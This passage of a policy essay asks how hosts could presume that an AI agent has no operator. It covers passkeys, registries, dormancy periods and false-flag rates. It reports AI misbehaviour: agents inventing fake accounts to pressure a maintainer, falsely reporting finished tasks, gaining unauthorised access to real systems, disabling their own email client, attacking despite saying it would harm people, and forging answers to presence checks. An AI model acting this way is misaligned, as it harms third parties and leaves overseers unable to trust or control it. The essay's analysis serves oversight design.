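An agent could produce false signs of owner activity without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose the retired engineer whose agent kept trading after his death had also told it not to let his subscriptions lapse and given it access to his email, where his login codes arrive. The host's inquiry reaches his inbox on 2 August 2026. The agent treats it as a renewal notice, logs in with a code and chooses to keep the service. The next inquiry is due on 29 January 2027, and the agent can answer that one too.

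Models have also invented people without being told to. AISI (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in October that a model under test had created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. In February, the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study had needed a lot of human help just to open email accounts. The two settings were very different, but a host shouldn't assume that opening accounts will stay difficult for agents.

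The best reply is to count only signs of activity that require a person's body or belongings. There are several such signs, and some burden honest operators more than others.

A *passkey* is a secret key stored on a device, which the user unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for how agents should prove their authority to websites, would have a person use a passkey to approve what the agent may do. The person reads a plain-language description of the permission, on a phone if the agent runs elsewhere, and signs it. The permission later expires. If only a person can renew it, each renewal gives the host a dated sign that the agent still has an operator, much as an owner's fresh consent does for a bank when a certificate of deposit matures. Signing might take half a minute, or longer if the operator has lost her phone. This check fails if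 the agent controls the device and knows the PIN, and it can't show that the operator read the description.

Identity checks are stronger evidence of who someone is, but they may happen only once. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to link agents to verified people in China, in which each person proves their identity once and then registers every new agent separately. Each registration is a deliberate act, but it shows only that the operator was there when the agent started. To learn whether she is still there, the host would have to make her renew the registration.

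*Personhood credentials* are meant to prove that the holder is a real person without revealing which one. According to *Personhood Credentials* (2025), some systems rely on scans of the iris or face. An agent has no iris, so an iris scan would be hard to forge, but it would show only that some person was present, not that the person operates the agent. Many honest operators would also refuse to have their eyes scanned to keep a price monitor running. Idena, another system the paper describes, uses a Turing test, which seems unlikely to stop a program built on a language model.

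A host could also send the operator a code by post. This takes a few days and fails if the operator has moved. An agent can't open an envelope, but a company that scans its customers' post could open it for the agent, and an operator's widower could type in the code without knowing what it was for.

For most agents, requiring a passkey approval once or twice a year seems reasonable. A host could reserve more demanding checks for agents that control a lot of money, or for replies that look wrong. A reply sent from the agent's own server four seconds after the inquiry suggests that the agent answered it, which the host would not have learned from silence.

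The host could also ask the agent when it last received an instruction. This takes almost no effort, but the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied sometimes reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. The host would therefore still need to check the agent's answer against the log.

These replies save the first premise for ordinary agents, such as a forgotten invoice sorter that has never had access to anyone's phone. They are weaker for an agent whose operator gave it access to everything he had, including his devices. The test is therefore least reliable for the agents that can probably do the most damage.

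### Who would be the holder

A bank can see every deposit, login and letter concerning an account. Often nobody can see that much about an agent. One company may rent out the server, another may supply the model, and the money may sit in a wallet that no company controls. An act by the operator might involve only one of these, and leave no trace in the others.

In the example of the student who forgot the agent that sells market summaries, the server company last recorded any activity by him on 5 January 2026, so it sends an inquiry on 4 July. If he had instead remembered the agent and logged in to the model provider's website on 20 May to raise its spending limit, the server company would not know. If the provider told it the date of his login, the inquiry would move to 16 November.

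The provider needs to share only the date of the operator's last verified act concerning this agent, not what the operator did. Even that may be impossible if all the operator's agents use the same access key, because the provider then can't tell them apart.

Someone must still be responsible for collecting the dates and asking the question. This duty could follow an order of priority, like the one the Supreme Court set for states that claim the same property. It could fall first to the company that runs the platform, since that company can stop the agent. If the operator runs the agent on his own machine, the duty could pass to the model provider, which can refuse the agent's requests. If the model runs on that machine too, the duty could fall only to the businesses that deal with the agent.

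An agent that runs entirely on a computer in a dead man's flat, and deals with no one who keeps records, would have no holder. Unclaimed property law has the same limit. It doesn't cover banknotes hidden in an attic, because no bank or company owes them to anyone or holds them for anyone.

Several proposals would make it easier to find whom to ask. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes tying an agent's actions to a verified human. *AI Identity* (2026) reports the Non-Human Identity Management Group's view that every identity issued to software needs an owner of record in an authoritative registry. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of legal entity, the *A-corp*, through which agents would do business. A bank can't telephone an agent or meet its manager, so under this proposal it would check the agent's digital signature against a registry, which should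 take a fraction of a second. The bank could also use the registry to trace the owner.

But a valid signature doesn't show that the owner is still there. An agent whose owner has died still has its signing key, and the registry would keep confirming the key until the credential expired or somebody revoked it. Hu and Fangting argue more broadly that the tools proposed for governing agents, including identifiers and liability rules, all assume a person who persists, watches the agent and can be found.

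A registry would be more useful here if it also recorded when the operator last did something verifiable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses certificates that would describe how an agent operates, based on claims by its user, the company that deployed it or an outside auditor. Those claims could include the date of the operator's last act. That date should come from a company that saw the act, because an agent might be able to make claims in the user's name.

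Some operators also don't want to be found. Leibo and colleagues warn that people may hide their control of an agent behind anonymous shell companies. A registry would then lead the host to a company with no staff. If the company never answered, the test would produce a false presumption that the agent has no operator. But pausing the agent would probably prompt the operator to come forward if he wanted it back.

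Even a host with a complete view has little reason to act on what it sees, because it collects a fee while the agent runs and risks a lawsuit if it pauses an agent that somebody wants.

A host would need protection like that in the 2016 Uniform Act, which protects holders from later claims if they substantially comply with its notice rules. A host that followed the procedure set out earlier would not be liable for losses from a pause. The protection should not cover deletion, or a pause after the operator has answered.

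This protection can't copy the Uniform Act exactly. A state can promise to cover a bank's losses because it has received the property, but nobody receives a paused agent. A statute could instead bar the operator's claim, leaving him with the loss. If an agent earns $200 a day and its operator takes two weeks to notice the pause, he loses $2,800. That seems fair if he ignored two clear messages, but not if the host sent them to a wrong address that he had already corrected.

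Until there is a statute, hosts could put the procedure in their terms of service. The terms would bind operators who accept them, but not other people who rely on the agent, such as a customer who had paid for a year of the student's market summaries and never agreed to a pause.

### How long to wait

One possible objection is that no dormancy period could be right for an AI agent. The periods in unclaimed property law, usually three or five years, are far too long for a program that can send thousands of messages a day. But a few days would be too short, because people use agents so that they don't have to attend to the work.

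METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put the *time horizon* of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Length is measured by how long a human expert would take, so the agent may finish much sooner.

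A 27-hour task takes an expert more than three working days, so with a period of two days, a host could send an inquiry while an agent was still on its first job. But in 180 days, an agent working around the clock at the expert's pace could attempt 160 such tasks, one after another. METR also found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, they will roughly triple during a 180-day period.

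The 27-hour figure is imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put this figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Even at 62 hours, an agent could attempt about 70 tasks in 180 days.

Time horizons are also only a rough guide, because they measure the difficulty of one task, not how long an operator expects to leave an agent alone. The sales manager's agent may take a few minutes to write her weekly report, but she would happily leave the agent alone for years. The length of the period should depend on how much harm the agent could do in a day and how much trouble an inquiry causes.

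A simple model shows how these two costs trade off. Suppose an operator is content and acts only when the host asks. A shorter period means more inquiries each year. A longer one means that if she disappears, the agent runs for longer before anybody asks, on average for half the period:

*yearly cost* = (365 ÷ *period in days*) × *cost of an inquiry* + *yearly chance of losing the operator* × *harm per day* × (*period in days* ÷ 2)

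The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

*best period in days* = √(730 × *cost of an inquiry* ÷ (*yearly chance of losing the operator* × *harm per day*))

With invented figures of $5 per inquiry, a 2% chance each year of losing the operator and $10 of harm a day, the best period is 135 days. Raising the harm a hundredfold, to $1,000 a day, makes the best period only ten times shorter, or about two weeks.

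An inquiry every two weeks would be a bad idea in practice because operators would soon answer without reading it. The model also leaves out the 30 days allowed for an answer, which would cost $30,000 at $1,000 a day. The host should limit what an agent like this can do until someone answers. It could block payments and outgoing messages on the day it sends the inquiry, but let the agent keep reading and preparing work.

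Hosts could count the agent's spending as well as days. An inquiry might be due 180 days after the operator's last act or once the agent has spent $2,000 since then, whichever comes first. A busy agent would then reach the limit sooner than an idle one.

Operators could also choose a period when they set up an agent, since they know what it is for. Somebody with a disaster-recovery agent might reasonably choose a year. But the host would need to set a maximum, or an operator could defeat the test with one instruction by choosing fifty years. A British customer can similarly keep an account from becoming dormant by telling the bank not to write.

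### How many inquiries would find something

Even if a host sees every sign and chooses a sensible period, most of its inquiries may go to operators who are still there. The figures below are invented, because nobody knows how many agents have no operator.

Suppose a host runs 10,000 agents, of which 200 have no operator. The test flags 90% of those and 15% of the rest. That makes 180 correct flags and 1,470 mistaken ones, so only 11% of flags are correct. The test is not especially bad in this example, since a flag multiplies the odds that an agent has no operator by six. Most flags are still wrong because those odds started at only 1 to 49.

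If 11% of flagged agents have no operator, that rate is high enough to justify sending an email, though far too low to justify deleting an agent. If 90% of the wrongly flagged operators answer, and each answer takes five minutes, they spend about 110 hours in total, or 37 minutes for each flagged agent that has no operator.

Their answers also remove 1,323 of the mistaken flags, leaving 147. If no operator-less agent answers, 180 of the 327 remaining flags are right, or 55%. If the host paused all 327 agents, it would pause 147 by mistake. That would still be worthwhile if leaving an operator-less agent running does more than about 0.8 times as much harm as mistakenly pausing an attended one.

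This result depends heavily on how many operators answer. At the 70% response rate used earlier for bank customers, 441 mistaken flags would remain, and only 29% of the pauses would be correct. Operators who have been silent for months may well be the ones who don't read email from their hosting company, so a 90% response rate could be optimistic.

The share of flags that are correct after the inquiry also depends on how common operator-less agents are. If only 20 of the 10,000 agents had no operator, that share would be about 11% instead of 55%. If 1,000 had none, it would be 87%. A host could estimate its own rate of operator-less agents by thoroughly investigating a few hundred agents chosen at random, whether or not the test had flagged them.

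Forged answers weaken the test more than either of these uncertainties does. The table uses the original figures and changes only the share of flagged operator-less agents that answer the inquiry.

| Operator-less agents that answer | Operator-less agents paused | Agents paused by mistake | Pauses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 147 | 55% |
| 50% | 90 | 147 | 38% |
| 90% | 18 | 147 | 11% |
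| All | 0 | 147 | 0% |

If 90% of agents without operators answer the inquiry, they reply as often as real operators do, so the inquiry adds no information and the rate returns to 11%. If more than 90% answer, silence becomes evidence that an agent has an operator, because people are more likely than software to leave an email unanswered. A host that kept pausing agents for not answering would then mostly penalize people who forgot to reply.

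Each forged answer also restarts the period, so the host won't look at that agent again for another 180 days. A host that can't check who is replying would do better to ignore the answers and investigate some of the flagged agents itself. The passkey approval described above therefore matters most at the inquiry.

### Accountability and risk

Finally, a critic could grant all three premises and object that the test measures the wrong thing. People fear that AI agents will do harm, and an agent can do harm even while its operator is present.

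Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to others. The models were taking part in security tests and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and connected them to the internet. One of the incidents took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not identify it until August at the earliest. The owner-activity test would have flagged none of these agents, since a large company was running them and its staff were studying the results.

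An operator can be attentive and still not control the agent. In one of Shapira and colleagues' experiments, someone other than the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its own email client. The owner was available throughout. Shapira and colleagues conclude that people tend to treat owners as responsible for their agents, but that agents don't reliably behave as if they were accountable to them.

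Questioning an agent more closely might not help much either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of a security incident from AISI's tests. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An operator who relied on its answers could have been reassured just before an attack.

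Conversely, many agents without operators are probably harmless. For example, an agent that has emailed a weather forecast to an abandoned inbox every morning since 2026 wastes a little electricity but does no other harm.

The objection is right that the test doesn't measure risk, and it would be a serious mistake for a host to use it as a safety test. It measures whether anyone is there to take responsibility, which matters mainly after something has gone wrong. Anthropic, for example, notified everyone affected by its incidents. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, investigated them and found that its agents had acted against real people and organisations. An agent with no operator could have caused the same harm with nobody to notice the transfers or warn the victims.

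An operator's absence might also make harm more likely over time. Hu and Fangting argue that an agent's behaviour can drift once monitoring and correction end, as its memory keeps growing and the provider may replace its underlying model. They report that agents on Spore.fun came to differ in ideology through exposure to social media alone. Their paper gives no rate at which drift becomes dangerous, so it supports checking on agents without operators but doesn't show that they are worse than others.

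A host therefore needs a separate check for danger, based on what an agent can reach and what it is doing. If an agent starts attacking other computers, the host should stop it at once, whether or not its operator is active. The host can also use this check to decide which flagged agents to investigate first when it can't investigate them all. It should start with those that can spend money or change other people's systems.

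Measuring accountability creates its own problem, because answering an inquiry can expose an operator to liability. Suppose an agent has been sending false invoices, and its operator receives the host's inquiry. Replying would identify him as the person to sue, so he may stay silent and hope that the host's presumption that the agent has no operator will protect him. The rules would have to provide that this presumption doesn't end an operator's liability for what the agent has done, just as the presumption of abandonment doesn't end an owner's rights.

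An operator might instead pay someone else to answer. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* calls such a person a straw principal, and concedes that checking identity only once per person weakens the protection against straw principals. A man who approves two hundred agents a day for a small fee would pass every test of human presence described above, although he directs none of them and couldn't pay for any harm they caused. A host could become suspicious of so many approvals from one person, but the test as written would count each one as an operator's act.
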